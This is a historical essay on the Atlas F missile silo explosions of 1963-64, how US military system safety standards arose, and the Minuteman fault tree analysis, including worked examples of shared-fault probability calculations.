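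Every step in the table crosses from one subsystem to another, and about half of the crossings used connections that were part of the design. The diesels powered the bus, and the bus ran the pumps that cooled the diesels, so an operator could disable an engine by switching off a circuit that the engine was supplying. The same switch also stopped the fire fog pump and the main exhaust fan, which might have cleared the vapour.

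The word "nonessential" probably made the order look safer than it was. Kane calls what was switched off the non-essential motor control center. In November 1963, three months before the accident, TRW Space Technology Laboratories defined this as the center feeding equipment "needed for missions other than a countdown mission". The name made sense for a launch, when a diesel could presumably run without cooling for the few minutes that mattered, but not for a missile that stood on the surface while people looked for a leak. The definition does not list the equipment on the circuit, so an officer who had read it would not have learned from it that the circuit fed the cooling pumps.

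The danger of the open oxygen valve also depended on the missile's position. An open drain valve sends oxygen back towards the storage tanks when the missile is down and its pipes are connected, but the missile was up, so the pipe ended in the open air above a fire. Similarly, the engine cutoff signal on Mercury-Redstone 1 was dangerous because of its timing and would have been harmless later in the flight.

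The board firmly concluded that the squadron commander had made an error and that the wiring panel and the fuel drain line both had design deficiencies. Kane, who had not seen any official finding, repeated a different theory, that the fan stopped, vapour collected in the exhaust duct on level 2 and exploded, and flying metal cut the cables that controlled the valve. Both accounts include the spilled fuel, the switch, the damaged wiring and the open valve. Kane remembered a muffled boom before the main explosion, which fits his theory, but he was unsure when he heard it. He also could not explain why the generator slowed down, which the loss of cooling water easily explains.

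Kane thought the basic problem was that the fuel pipes on the platform should have drained before it rose but had not. To address this first step, the Air Force required crews to drain the fuel line by hand for 20 minutes before an exercise, and engineers designed a new valve to stop the line from leaking.

### Walker site 2, 9 March 1964

Twenty-five days after the loss of site 5, a crew attempted an exercise at site 2, which had failed all seven of its earlier ones. The lift stopped after raising the missile about three feet. An alarm showed that oxygen in the silo had reached 25 percent, which suggested a spill. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, so replacing only a twentieth of the silo's air with pure oxygen would set off the alarm. The crew started the abort sequence, but the lift would not go down.

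Liquid oxygen in a missile keeps boiling, and a boil-off valve normally lets out the gas. Under the emergency procedure, the crew could open this valve by pressing a button. The head of the evaluating crew decided against it because there was already too much oxygen in the silo. A team went into the silo to repair the lift. By 14:39, an hour and 13 minutes after the crew had started on the emergency checklist, the pressure in the oxygen tank had passed 30 pounds per square inch. The valve then opened automatically and threw out both liquid and gas. The team in the silo got out. Smoke came from the exhaust system, first white, then grey, then black, and the first of two explosions came at 14:53.

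According to the board, the cold liquid had hit the wire ropes that held up the platform, and the ropes had broken. The loaded missile dropped three feet, and the wall between its fuel and oxygen tanks ruptured. A free fall from that height lasts less than half a second and ends at about 14 feet per second, or a little over 9 miles an hour.

The board gave the basic cause as an error of judgement by the crew. It reasoned that if the valve had been open, the pressure would have settled at a safe level and maintenance workers could have repaired the lift. This is probably right, but the crew had kept the valve closed to avoid making a visible hazard worse, just as the officers at site 5 had cut the power to prevent sparks. Neither group seems to have known what else its decision would affect. The board's finding also does not address why the lift stuck or why a valve meant to open under pressure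 could spray the ropes holding up the missile, which a designer would want to know.

The valve seems to have worked correctly at 30 pounds per square inch, and the ropes presumably held the platform at normal temperatures. Nobody had intended the ropes to come into contact with liquid oxygen. The path between the valve and the ropes was an accidental interface, like several in the Air Force's 1963 design briefs.

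### Altus site 6, 14 May 1964

General Dynamics, the parent company of Convair, had just finished a set of modifications called Red Heat at Altus, and the exercise was the final test before the company returned the site to the Air Force. An Air Force crew operated the console under the contractor's supervision.

Rapid loading of oxygen began at 11:05. Four minutes later, when the missile was almost full, sensors detected a high concentration of oxygen in the silo. The crew started to drain the missile. When the fire alarm went off, they turned on the fog system, but no water came because a valve had failed to open. Two men who went into the silo found a great deal of oxygen and, on their way out, saw fire in the exhaust duct on level 2. At 11:38 workers began to open the silo doors by hand so that a fan on a truck could blow the oxygen out. As the doors parted, the television monitors showed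 fire and smoke. The first of three explosions came at 11:48. AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *577th SMS* reports that it threw the 75-ton concrete doors about 20 feet, and that the Air Force never rebuilt the site.

The crew commander, Major Casimir Harazda, later found an audio tape of the accident, recorded that day and about 45 minutes long, in an old foot locker. Its track titles give roughly the same order of events as Simpson's account, including a high temperature in the missile's equipment pod before the fire.

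The board could not establish the cause for certain, but it thought the most probable one was a misalignment at the liquid oxygen disconnects, where the silo's large pipe met the pipe on the launch platform. Oxygen then leaked heavily during loading and a fire started. The board counted the failed fog system as a contributing factor, because water might have prevented the fire. Its explanation does not cover what ignited the fire.

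General Dynamics had noticed alignment problems during the modifications, and its records showed that it had corrected them. If the board was right, the correction had not worked or had not lasted.

### Which of the four were interface faults

| Site | Board's explanation | How sure the board was | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker 1 | Contaminated oxygen or broken filter bolts | Undecided between the two | Component failure if the bolts broke first, otherwise unclear |
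| Walker 5 | Spilled fuel, loss of cooling, burnt wiring | Firm | Interaction accident |
| Walker 2 | Crew kept the boil-off valve closed | Firm | Interaction accident that began with a stuck lift |
| Altus 6 | Misaligned oxygen disconnects | Most probable cause only | Interface fault |

Of the four explosions, only the one at Altus involved an interface fault in the narrow sense, a mismatch between two parts where they connect. An inspector could have examined either half of the disconnect and found nothing wrong, because alignment depends on both halves. But a worker may instead have installed one half outside its tolerance, which would make the case similar to the valves fitted backwards in the 1963 briefs.

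Under a looser definition, Site 5 was also partly an interface fault. The diesels needed cooling water while they ran, but the design supplied it from a circuit whose name implied that people could do without it. That mismatch did no harm until fuel had spilled and an officer had given an order, so "interaction accident" describes the loss better.

Leveson's sentence about unnoticed interface problems therefore only partly fits these accidents. The circular cooling arrangement and the ropes near the boil-off valve seem to have gone unnoticed, or at least nobody had warned the crews about them, but the contractor did notice the misalignment at Altus.

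### What different checks could have caught

Tests of single components would have been more useful than the interface explanation suggests. At site 1, an inspection of the filter might have found cracked bolts, if the bolts did break before the fire. A test of the fog system at Altus should have exposed the water valve that would not open. But component tests would have missed the main problems at sites 2 and 5. The boil-off valve would have passed a pressure test, and a diesel would have passed a running test as long as its cooling pumps were on.

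An interface check at site 5 could have tested whether the fuel pipe was empty before its two halves separated. The oxygen side had such a safeguard, since TRW Space Technology Laboratories describes equipment that drained the main ten-inch oxygen line before the platform rose. At Altus the contractor checked the joint and found the fault, but had no proof that the repair had worked. The repair was then tested in the loading exercise, with thousands of gallons of liquid oxygen.

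To find the danger to the ropes at site 2, someone would have had to analyse the whole silo, because the danger would not have been clear from a list of planned connections. The analyst would have started from a dangerous state, such as loose oxygen around a fuelled missile, and worked back to everything that could produce it or make it worse. They would have asked where each valve discharges when the missile is down, up or stuck in between, and what else stops when an operator opens each switch. The question about switches leads fairly directly to the cooling pumps. The question about valves is harder, because the analyst has to imagine a lift that stops after three feet and a valve that stays shut for over an hour.

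Much of the material for such an analysis existed before the second explosion. The 1963 reliability report divided the silo and missile into functional blocks and described what each one did, using the associate contractors' own documents. But its purpose was to estimate how likely the equipment was to work, and a pump switched off on purpose has not failed in that sense. The report's list of illustrations includes separate failure-reporting forms or schemes from General Dynamics, General Electric, ITT Kellogg, Rocketdyne and Arma. Probably no single contractor's form would have covered the fire at site 5, which involved a fuel pipe, a diesel engine, control electronics and an oxygen valve.

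The crews would also have needed to know what an analysis had found. At site 5 there was no checklist for a fuel spill with the missile raised, so a single line saying that the nonessential bus powered the diesels' cooling might have been enough. At site 2 the crew had a procedure, but an experienced officer overruled part of it, so he would have needed to know what the button was for.

The Air Force eventually found a cheaper protection. Kane recalled that it revised the manual, after site 5 or a later loss, so that crews filled the silo's oxygen tanks with liquid nitrogen before an exercise. Nitrogen flows through the same pipes and does not feed a fire. Liquid nitrogen is colder than liquid oxygen, so it could also have broken the ropes at site 2. But the missile would have fallen with no oxygen aboard to mix with its fuel.

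## How the safety of the whole system became a contract requirement

In April 1962, the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division issued BSD Exhibit 62-41, which required missile contractors to look for hazards across a whole system. An exhibit is attached to a contract and binds the firm that signs it. The rule was already in place when the first Atlas F silo exploded in June 1963. Broader documents followed the exhibit: MIL-S-38130 in 1963, MIL-S-38130A in 1966 and MIL-STD-882 in 1969. The Department of Defense still uses a revision of MIL-STD-882.

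The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces each requirement back to the document that introduced it. It is a late source and contains some errors, such as dating Exhibit 62-41 to April 1960 in one place and April 1962 in another. April 1962 is much more likely, because the exhibit's number starts with 62 and the Air Force did not open a system safety office at its missile division until July 1960.

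### What missile contractors had to do from 1962

Under Exhibit 62-41 a contractor had to write a safety plan and submit its managerial and technical procedures to the Air Force for approval. It had to list the hazards of its design and sort them into four classes: safe, marginal, critical and catastrophic. It then had to choose remedies in a fixed order of preference. The first was a design that minimized the hazard. If that was not possible, the contractor should add a safety device, or failing that a warning device, and only as a last resort a special procedure for the crew.

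At the silos, engineers could run fuel and oxygen pipes on opposite sides of a launch facility (design), fit an interlock to a missile lift (safety device), install an oxygen alarm (warning device) or write a checklist (procedure). The Atlas F crews depended heavily on alarms and checklists, the two remedies the Air Force now ranked lowest.

The handbook traces fifteen general requirements to the exhibit. One is explicitly about interfaces and required contractors to set "interface requirements, responsibilities, and standards." Another, to bring all the participants together, is closely related. The rest include hazard lists, tests, training, manuals and progress reports. Counting the rows of a later summary is crude, but it suggests that interfaces were one concern among many in 1962.

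The exhibit was also limited to ballistic missiles, and its procedures ended with "installation or assembly and checkout." The three Walker missiles exploded in exercises that the Air Force ran after the contractor had handed over the sites. Exhibit 62-41 would not have covered those exercises even if it had been in the Atlas F contracts.

In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable, so contractors had to provide the Air Force with a safety programme as well as hardware. According to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), Minuteman was the first weapon system to have a formal safety programme required by contract.

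### From missiles to all military systems

In September 1963 the Air Force extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems through MIL-S-38130. Contractors now had to perform three kinds of safety analysis. A failure mode analysis covers how each part can fail and what happens if it does. An operational analysis covers the people and procedures. The third kind was a "system integration" analysis, which, judging by its name, was the first separate study of the interfaces between subsystems.

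MIL-S-38130A followed in June 1966. Contractors now had to begin with a "Gross Hazard Study", a broad survey without probabilities, while the system was still a concept. They also had to consider transport and supply, and to continue the safety work when a system was modernised or refitted. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, this revision also introduced the objective of ensuring that "normal operation" of one subsystem could not degrade the safety of another.

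This is the clearest statement about interfaces in the series, because it covers accidents in which no part has failed. To meet the objective, a contractor had to find out how its equipment, when working as intended, would affect everyone else's, because even reliable equipment could still cause such an accident.

According to Leveson, the Department of Defense also issued a directive in 1966 requiring a system safety programme in all development and modification contracts. Three years later it replaced the Air Force specification with a standard for all the services, MIL-STD-882, titled *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969). Contractors had to identify possible interface problems while the system was still a concept, and in the next phase to study the interfaces between subsystems and those of the complete system. The standard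 covered the system's whole life, including its use in the field. It applied even to small programmes, so the buyer could "tailor" it by leaving some analyses out.

### Who analyses what

These documents led to a division of labour that engineers still use. Each supplier performs a subsystem hazard analysis on its own equipment. The supplier knows that equipment better than anyone else, but may not know how neighbouring equipment will use the equipment's output. Engineers then use these results in a system hazard analysis to look for hazards that arise when the subsystems are joined.

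The handbook gives a good example from the PAVE LOW helicopter. A safety engineer found that if a radar circuit lost voltage, the aircraft would receive a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The radar's maker could have discovered in a subsystem analysis that the output was wrong without power, but only someone who knew how the aircraft used that output could see that it was a command to fly into the ground. The engineer then checked with the RF-4C and A-7D aircraft programmes, which had the same system. All the aircraft soon had to stop flying certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

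The system analysis is also a much bigger job. Suppose seven suppliers each list 20 dangerous conditions in their own equipment, making 140 entries in total. The suppliers form 21 pairs, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of one condition from each side, so there are 8,400 combinations to consider, before counting any that involve three or more suppliers. Nobody can study all of them with equal care. An analyst can save a lot of work by starting from a few outcomes that must never happen and working backwards to their causes, as the builders of fault trees did for Minuteman.

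Someone also has to be responsible for the system analysis. A prime contractor can demand analyses from its own subcontractors, but an associate contractor has no such power over other associate contractors. The buyer therefore has to write the duty into a contract. By the 1990s the military standard had a separate task for this, "contractor integration", alongside the subsystem and system hazard analyses.

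Papers that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy satellite agency, declassified in 2015 include an example of such a duty. A firm they call DAC, evidently the Douglas Aircraft Company, was to be responsible for "all interface analysis" of the nonmetallic materials that other associate contractors supplied for a laboratory module (NRO, 2015). The module was probably part of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station that the Air Force planned in the 1960s but never flew. Apparently nobody had the same responsibility when firms chose asphalt and sealants for the missile sites.

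### The standard today

Later revisions of the standard changed the method more than the division of labour. In 1977 the Department of Defense added categories for how often a hazard was likely to lead to harm, and let programmes formally accept some risks. The 1984 revision was the first to deal with software in detail. Revision D, which Leveson calls "watered-down", was issued in 2000 during a campaign to cut back military standards, and left the choice of methods largely to contractors.

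Revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), restored detailed tasks. Task 204 is the subsystem hazard analysis. Task 205 is the system hazard analysis, in which the contractor looks for hazards at the interfaces between subsystems and in the integrated design, including its software.

Revision E is still in force. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, part of a guide to defence procurement, dates the current text to 27 September 2023. In slides from the defence industry association NDIA (2024), a working group reported 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force was to prepare revision F and then revision G if the responsible bodies approved. But the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety instruction dated 1 May, still refers to revision E.

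Contractors do not always have to carry out these tasks. According to the summary of *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* on EverySpec, an online library of standards, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory if a contract cites the standard without naming a task. Section 4 requires contractors to consider interfaces when they identify hazards, but the separate system hazard analysis is compulsory only when the buyer requests it. A buyer who forgets to request it could receive a careful analysis of every subsystem but no full analysis of how they work together.

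### Leveson's account and the order of events

Leveson describes system safety as a response to the unnoticed interface problems and silo explosions of the early missile programmes. Investigators traced a large percentage of the early losses to flaws in design, operations and management, and the Air Force learned to treat safety as a property of the whole system. Leveson adds in her 2003 paper that the faults were so expensive to correct that the Air Force retired the missile and rushed Minuteman into service.

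Her account is plausible as a story, but the dates do not support all of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The engineer Amos Wood urges aircraft makers to focus continuously on safety in design |
| 1954 | C. O. Miller, an aviation safety specialist, uses "systems safety" in the title of a paper |
| July 1960 | The Air Force opens a system safety office at its missile division |
| December 1960 | A Titan I missile explodes in a test silo |
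| July and August 1961 | The Air Force studies how to prevent an accidental Minuteman launch |
| April 1962 | The Air Force issues Exhibit 62-41 |
| Autumn 1962 | System safety becomes a deliverable on Minuteman |
| June 1963 | The first Atlas F silo explodes |
| September 1963 | The Air Force issues MIL-S-38130 |
| February to May 1964 | Three more Atlas F silos explode |
| June 1966 | The Air Force issues MIL-S-38130A |
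| July 1969 | The Department of Defense issues MIL-STD-882 |

The Atlas F explosions cannot have led to the safety office, Exhibit 62-41 or the Minuteman requirement, because all three came before them. This order of events is easy to miss in Leveson's 2003 paper. She correctly dates the first specification to 1962, but says only that the explosions happened within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational.

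The same difficulty applies to Leveson's claim, in her shorter article, that systems engineering as well as system safety developed as a result of these losses. Ramo-Wooldridge was already doing systems engineering on Atlas in the mid-1950s, and an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the ballistic missile programme designed each missile and its ground equipment as one entity from the start. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson herself puts the beginning of system safety earlier, saying that the approach has existed since the 1950s.

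The Atlas F losses are a much more plausible reason for the requirement's growth than for its origin. MIL-S-38130 appeared only three months after the first explosion, which is probably too soon for an accident to have shaped a military specification. But by 1966 the Air Force had lost all four silos, and the changes it then made to the requirement matched what had gone wrong. MIL-S-38130A extended the safety work to modernisation and refitting, and the Altus silo had exploded in the final test after a set of modifications. MIL-STD-882 also covered systems in service, like the missiles at Walker. The match in dates and subjects does not prove that the losses caused these changes, since many aircraft were also modified, but it makes Leveson's explanation reasonable for the later documents.

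### The Titan I test silo

An earlier loss could have influenced the 1962 specification. On 3 December 1960, the Air Force was testing a Titan I missile in a silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The crew had loaded the missile with propellant and raised it on a lift. As the lift was bringing it back down, the missile fell and exploded, destroying the silo.

Leveson quotes a passage from a January 1984 Air Force handbook that almost certainly describes this accident. The handbook attributes it to the counterweights that balanced the silo's lift. Their designers had considered raising a fuelled missile for launch, but not lowering it again if it wasn't fired. On the first attempt to lower a fuelled missile, the drive held the load "for all but the last five feet."

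The passage gives no name or date. Leveson presents it as one of the Atlas F accidents, but the details do not fit any of them. The missile at Walker site 2 also fell, but from a lift that had stuck on the way up. The handbook gives the silo a diameter of 40 feet, which was the size of a Titan I silo, while Atlas F silos were about 52 feet across. In another accident in the same quotation, a falling 120-ton door killed five people, but nobody was hurt in the four Atlas F explosions. The handbook evidently combines examples from several missiles.

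If the handbook is right about the cause, the Titan I loss was an interface fault between a machine and a procedure. The designers built a lift for missiles that would go up full and not come back, and the test crew's procedure sent one down full. A test of the lift against its own requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the requirements omitted the return journey. This is a better example of Leveson's argument than most of the Atlas F explosions are. (The designers of the Atlas F, by contrast, had provided for the missile's return.)

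The Titan I accident may have given the Air Force's safety staff a strong argument for Exhibit 62-41, which followed sixteen months later. But the Air Force had already decided that missile safety needed a specialised staff, having opened its safety office five months before the explosion. Lewis and Haug write in *The System Safety Handbook* that silo accidents before Minuteman "probably provided at least part of the incentive" for formal system safety. The 1984 account was written long after the events, and its author may have simplified the cause to make a point about design.

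### Accidental launch, cost and the missing pilot

The Air Force was worried well before April 1962 that a missile launched by mistake could start a nuclear war. A list of papers in the redacted report of the Fletcher Committee (2016) includes the terms of reference for a Minuteman "Flexibility and Safety Study Group", dated 26 July 1961. On 14 August an associate director of the programme sent Boeing and other contractors a message about a technical directive on unauthorised launch. By the end of that month Space Technology Laboratories had a preliminary study of extra protection against inadvertent launch.

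This motive explains why Minuteman got the requirement first better than the silo explosions do. Minuteman burned solid propellant, so it had no liquid oxygen to spill, but it was also ready to fire at all times. An Atlas F crew had to load oxygen for several minutes and then raise the missile, which left time to notice a mistake. Another, simpler explanation is that Minuteman was the big missile programme still in development in 1962, and adding a requirement is much easier while a design is in progress than after it is finished.

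Several firms built the equipment between the launch officer and the engine, so a false launch command may well cross an interface, but it could also come from a single faulty switch. The Air Force had to analyse the whole system in either case. The fear of accidental launch is therefore a strong argument for system safety, but little evidence of how often interfaces had failed.

The cost of losing a missile has a similar weakness as evidence, because a badly made hose can destroy a missile just as thoroughly as a mismatch between two contractors, and at the same cost. Gordon pointed to costly accidents in 1964. *System Safety*, an Air Force paper (Hensley, 1966), described the aim as conserving weapons that accidents would needlessly destroy and avoiding expensive alterations to finished ones. Both accounts date from close to the events and deserve more weight than later memories.

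The economic argument for safety programmes, at least, was good. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the contractor's safety programme for the Navy's F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. Through 1981 the F-14 had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, against 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no formal safety programme. As the handbook warns, this does not prove the programme worked, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions.

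Leveson emphasises that missiles had no pilot. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of these accidents on pilots. When a missile exploded, there was no pilot to blame, so investigators had to look at the design and the organisation. There was also no pilot to rescue a faulty missile, as Porch had noted in 1962. This helps to explain why habits from aviation did not suit missiles. It cannot be the whole reason, though, because the handbook traces the first quantitative system safety analysis to 1958 and the Dyna-Soar, a planned space glider with a pilot aboard, whose engineers were worried about how to rescue the pilot.

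Interface failures can therefore account for less than half of the case for the 1962 specification. The Titan I accident is the only loss before April 1962 that looks like a clear interface fault, and the source for its cause is a handbook written 23 years later. Interface problems made up just under a third of the count of the U.S. Air Force's 1963 design briefs, which also suggests a large minority. Accidental launch and the price of a missile are stronger reasons for the Air Force to have acted when it did, but interface problems are more useful for explaining what it asked for. If component failures had been the only worry, the Air Force could have demanded better components from each supplier, without a separate analysis of how those components worked together.

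## The Minuteman fault tree programme

A Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles in unattended silos and five underground control centres. Buried cables carried coded commands to the silos, along with test signals and reports on the missiles' condition. The Fletcher Committee, a panel of outside experts advising the Air Force, compared a squadron to "one big digital computer" in its *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The panel worried that a fault in this network could launch one missile, or all 50, without an order.

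One of its examples was the mechanical decoder that guarded the start of the countdown in each silo. The decoder moved forward one step for each correct digit of an 18-digit binary code and reset at the first wrong digit. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such codes. If a broken circuit fed the decoder random signals at about ten codes a second, it would make that many tries in a little over seven hours. The committee thought a launch was probable within about 15 hours. It suggested making the decoder wait a minute after each wrong code, which would stretch the seven hours to about six months.

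### Bell's study and the hot-water tank

The Air Force had already asked Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, to look for ways the launch controls could fail. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm, completed its *Launch Control Safety Study* on 15 September 1962. Its engineers invented the fault tree for this study. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell with the technique and dates it to about 1961. He adds that Dave Haasl of Boeing recognised its wider value in 1963.

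Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints two sections of Bell's study, which covered the WS-133A, an earlier version of the Minuteman system. Boeing revised the plan's schedule after letters from other contractors in June 1963.

Bell's engineers explained the method with a household hot-water tank. The unwanted event, F, is that the tank bursts. This requires the relief valve to fail (A) while the heat stays on. The heat stays on if the temperature sensor does not signal the controller (B), the controller does not signal the gas valve (C) or the gas valve does not close (D). In symbols,

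F = A(B + C + D),

where multiplication means AND and the plus sign means OR. If each of the four faults has a probability of 0.001, the tank bursts with a probability of about 0.001 × 0.003, or three in a million.

The order of the faults also matters. If the gas valve sticks while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement and somebody turns off the heater. There is no such warning if the relief valve has already failed, so the dangerous sequence usually starts with that failure.

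### Seven firms and one tree

Boeing's contract required an analysis of two unwanted events. Boeing defined an inadvertent launch as an unwanted ignition of the first stage, with the silo cover open, caused by one or more faults. It defined a faulty launch as an authorised launch that went wrong and landed an armed warhead outside its permitted area. Bell had also counted ignition under a closed cover, which it called an "in-silo explosion", as an inadvertent launch. Boeing's definitions excluded such explosions, although they could kill a maintenance crew.

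Seven firms each had to draw fault trees for their own equipment. Thiokol, Aerojet and Hercules made the three rocket stages, Autonetics the guidance, AVCO the re-entry vehicle and Sylvania much of the ground electronics. The seventh, Boeing, was evidently also the integrating contractor, which built the trees for the whole weapon.

The integrating contractor had to check the firms' fault trees for compatibility, "coordinate interface problems in the analyses" and tell each firm what further information it needed. It could not order a design change. Any firm could recommend one, but had to discuss it with the others and send it to the Air Force for a decision.

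The firms met every month and had to send people who could promise a date for supplying missing data. The integrating contractor logged these promises. It also had to remove from the published reports anything a firm had marked as proprietary. This rule presumably made firms more willing to share their data with Boeing, but another firm reading the combined report might not see a detail that affected its own equipment.

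Boeing divided the work into five parts. One covered inadvertent launch from the system on alert, and another covered faulty launch. The other three dealt with tests and maintenance:

- tests and calibrations that the control centres commanded, including the effect of testing one silo on the rest of the system
- the equipment that contractors used to assemble and check out the system
- the equipment that crews used for maintenance.

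For both kinds of equipment, the analysts had to identify the "unsafe residual" effects a failure could leave behind. For example, a faulty test set might leave a relay closed even after technicians had disconnected the test set. The missile would then return to alert without one of its protections.

Testing deserved the attention it received. The Fletcher Committee had noted that major weapon accidents happened most often during tests and exercises, when people remove safeguards. The four Atlas F silo explosions of 1963 and 1964 also happened during exercises. In a Minuteman test, electrical signals ran through all the vital launch equipment, and the test partly bypassed the input decoder's safeguards.

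The fault trees covered failures of the test equipment, and checklists covered much of what the crews did. The *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards, Minimum* (1962) required a crew installing or removing a missile to confirm that the safety switch was locked, that six safety pins were in place and that the decoder's cavity was empty.

### AND gates, OR gates and a shared connector

Two faults are independent if neither changes the chance of the other. For independent faults A and B, the two gates have simple formulas:

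AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The last term in the OR formula subtracts the cases with both faults, which would otherwise be counted twice. Bell's engineers left it out of their calculations because it is tiny when both probabilities are small.

Suppose two independent channels protect a missile, and a false firing signal gets through only if both fail. If each channel fails with probability 10⁻³, both fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

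Now suppose that both channels run through the same connector, and that a short circuit in it defeats both of them. If this has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the total is

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The connector makes the system about a hundred times more likely to fail, even though it is ten times as reliable as either channel. Better channels would hardly help, because even if both were perfect, the system's probability of failure would still be 10⁻⁴.

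This is easy to miss when different firms make the channels. Each firm would include the connector in its tree and correctly report a failure probability of about 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻³. An integrating contractor who multiplied the two probabilities would get 1.21 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 80 times too low.

Boeing warned its analysts about such "interacting branches". A fault that appears on both sides of an AND gate always makes the simple calculation too low. On both sides of an OR gate it makes the result too high, which is safer and often makes little difference. The solution is to write out the logic before putting in any numbers. If K is the connector fault and A and B are the other faults in the two channels, then

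(A + K)(B + K) = K + AB,

and K now appears only once. Boeing also allowed a quicker method, in which the analyst treats the shared fault as certain everywhere except in one place.

| Calculation | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| No shared connector | 10⁻⁶ |
| Shared connector, multiplying the two firms' reports | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shared connector, counted once | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Boeing's quicker method | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

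The quick answer is about 11 times too high, but it would not lead an analyst to approve a dangerous design. Boeing added that a shared fault can matter even if it looks negligible beside the other faults at an OR gate. In the example, K contributes only about a tenth as much as A to the first channel's failures, so an analyst might drop it.

The algebra works only if the analysts know that the two connectors are the same object. If one firm calls it K and the other X17, someone has to compare the drawings, which is a strong reason for having an integrating contractor. Analysts also can't use the algebra to find a shared cause that nobody has drawn in the fault tree, such as heat that damages both channels.

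The Fletcher Committee raised a similar objection to assuming that people act independently. It pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers "occur in spurts", so two launch officers in similar surroundings might not go wrong independently.

### How long a fault lasts

Two faults under an AND gate have to exist at the same time, so the danger depends on how long each one lasts. Let λ be the rate at which a fault occurs and τ the time until someone repairs it or makes the missile safe. Fault 1 occurs at rate λ₁, and the chance that fault 2 is already present is about λ₂τ₂. Adding the cases in the opposite order gives Boeing's formula for two faults:

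λ = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

For faults that normal maintenance detected, Boeing set τ at 48 hours. Suppose two such faults each occur once in a million hours. They then coincide at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 96, or 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour. Over ten years, and after multiplying by 50 for the missiles in a squadron, this gives a probability of about 0.0004. If one of the faults instead goes unnoticed for a year, the probability rises to nearly 0.04. (These failure rates are invented.)

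This is why Bell's engineers drew a separate tree for the status system, the equipment that reported the missiles' condition to the control centres. A fault in this system could not launch a missile, but it could hide another fault that helped to cause a launch. For example, a light in the control centre was supposed to come on when a safety switch moved to "armed". If the light failed, the switch could stay armed for a long time without anyone knowing.

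Bell also calculated how much protection a crew gets from monitoring only one of two devices. Even if the crew spots and corrects that device's faults at once, the chance of a dangerous combination falls only by about half. This is because if the unmonitored device fails first, a momentary fault in the other is enough to cause the accident. With n evenly spaced checks of one device, counting one at the end of the period, the probability is (1 + 1/n)/2 times its original value, so ten checks reduce it by 45 percent. The result is the same whether the crew checks the more reliable device or the less reliable one.

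### An inadvertent launch, branch by branch

Boeing illustrated the construction of a tree with an inadvertent launch. An OR gate at the top joins three branches:

1. Something wrongly starts the final launch sequence at its beginning. Almost any equipment that handles commands could cause this, and once the sequence has started, nothing can stop it.
2. Something wrongly enters the sequence partway through, while random failures have already completed the steps it skipped.
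3. Random failures carry out the necessary launch steps separately, without any command.

The analyst then divides each branch further. Boeing divided the first branch into faults inside the missile's digital control unit, faults in the equipment that sent it commands, and combinations of the two. It acknowledged that other divisions were possible, but this one was useful for "bookkeeping" because analysts could study each portion completely before "tangling with the maze of total interactions."

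This order of work is sensible, but it leaves the interfaces until last. Each of the first two branches can go to a team that knows the equipment, but no team is clearly responsible for the combinations. Analysing the combinations is also the easiest part to shorten if the schedule slips.

Bell's more detailed tree for the older system shows how a test feature could create a path to a launch. An ignition signal needed both a driver circuit that fired and a path to the missile, so the tree joined these conditions with an AND gate. A switch normally blocked the path, but a short circuit in a "test load", evidently a part fitted for testing, could carry the signal around the switch. The tree therefore joined the switch and the test load with an OR gate.

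A launch generally also required a second device, the launch enable system, to be armed. The Fletcher Committee had recommended it in 1961, and the Air Force had added it by the time of Bell's study. Its designers made it arm itself if it lost its control signal, so that a single explosion that cut the cables from one control centre would not disable ten missiles in a war. Many single faults could therefore arm it, and Bell found that its branch of the fault tree consisted mostly of OR gates. It still added protection, but much less than a device that stayed unarmed when its cable broke.

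Bell also noticed that if faults in the data processing equipment caused an accidental launch, the launch would almost always be complete. If the equipment produced a false launch command, the programmer, which controlled the launch steps, would probably work normally and carry out the command. Random faults in the programmer itself were much more likely to make the missile explode in its silo. As in other interaction accidents, a complete accidental launch could thus depend on most of the missile working properly.

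### "Properly connected and properly operated"

Seven firms could combine their trees only if they all made the same assumptions, so Boeing set ground rules. The analysts treated failures as random. They also assumed that any equipment needed for a fault to spread would work, so they did not count on a second failure to block the first. If this second assumption is wrong, the calculated probability is too high, which is safer than too low.

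Boeing also made two riskier choices. It defined a fault as a malfunction "excluding human intervention", and it started its analysis from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated."

Boeing called this only a baseline, which any analysis needs. A cable that later broke would still appear in the tree as a random failure. But a design mismatch is part of the baseline. It exists in every missile from the first day and has no failure rate. Suppose an accident requires two independent conditions, joined by an AND gate, each with a probability of 10⁻³. If a mismatch between two firms' equipment makes one of them permanently true, the real probability of an accident is 10⁻³, while the tree still gives 10⁻⁶.

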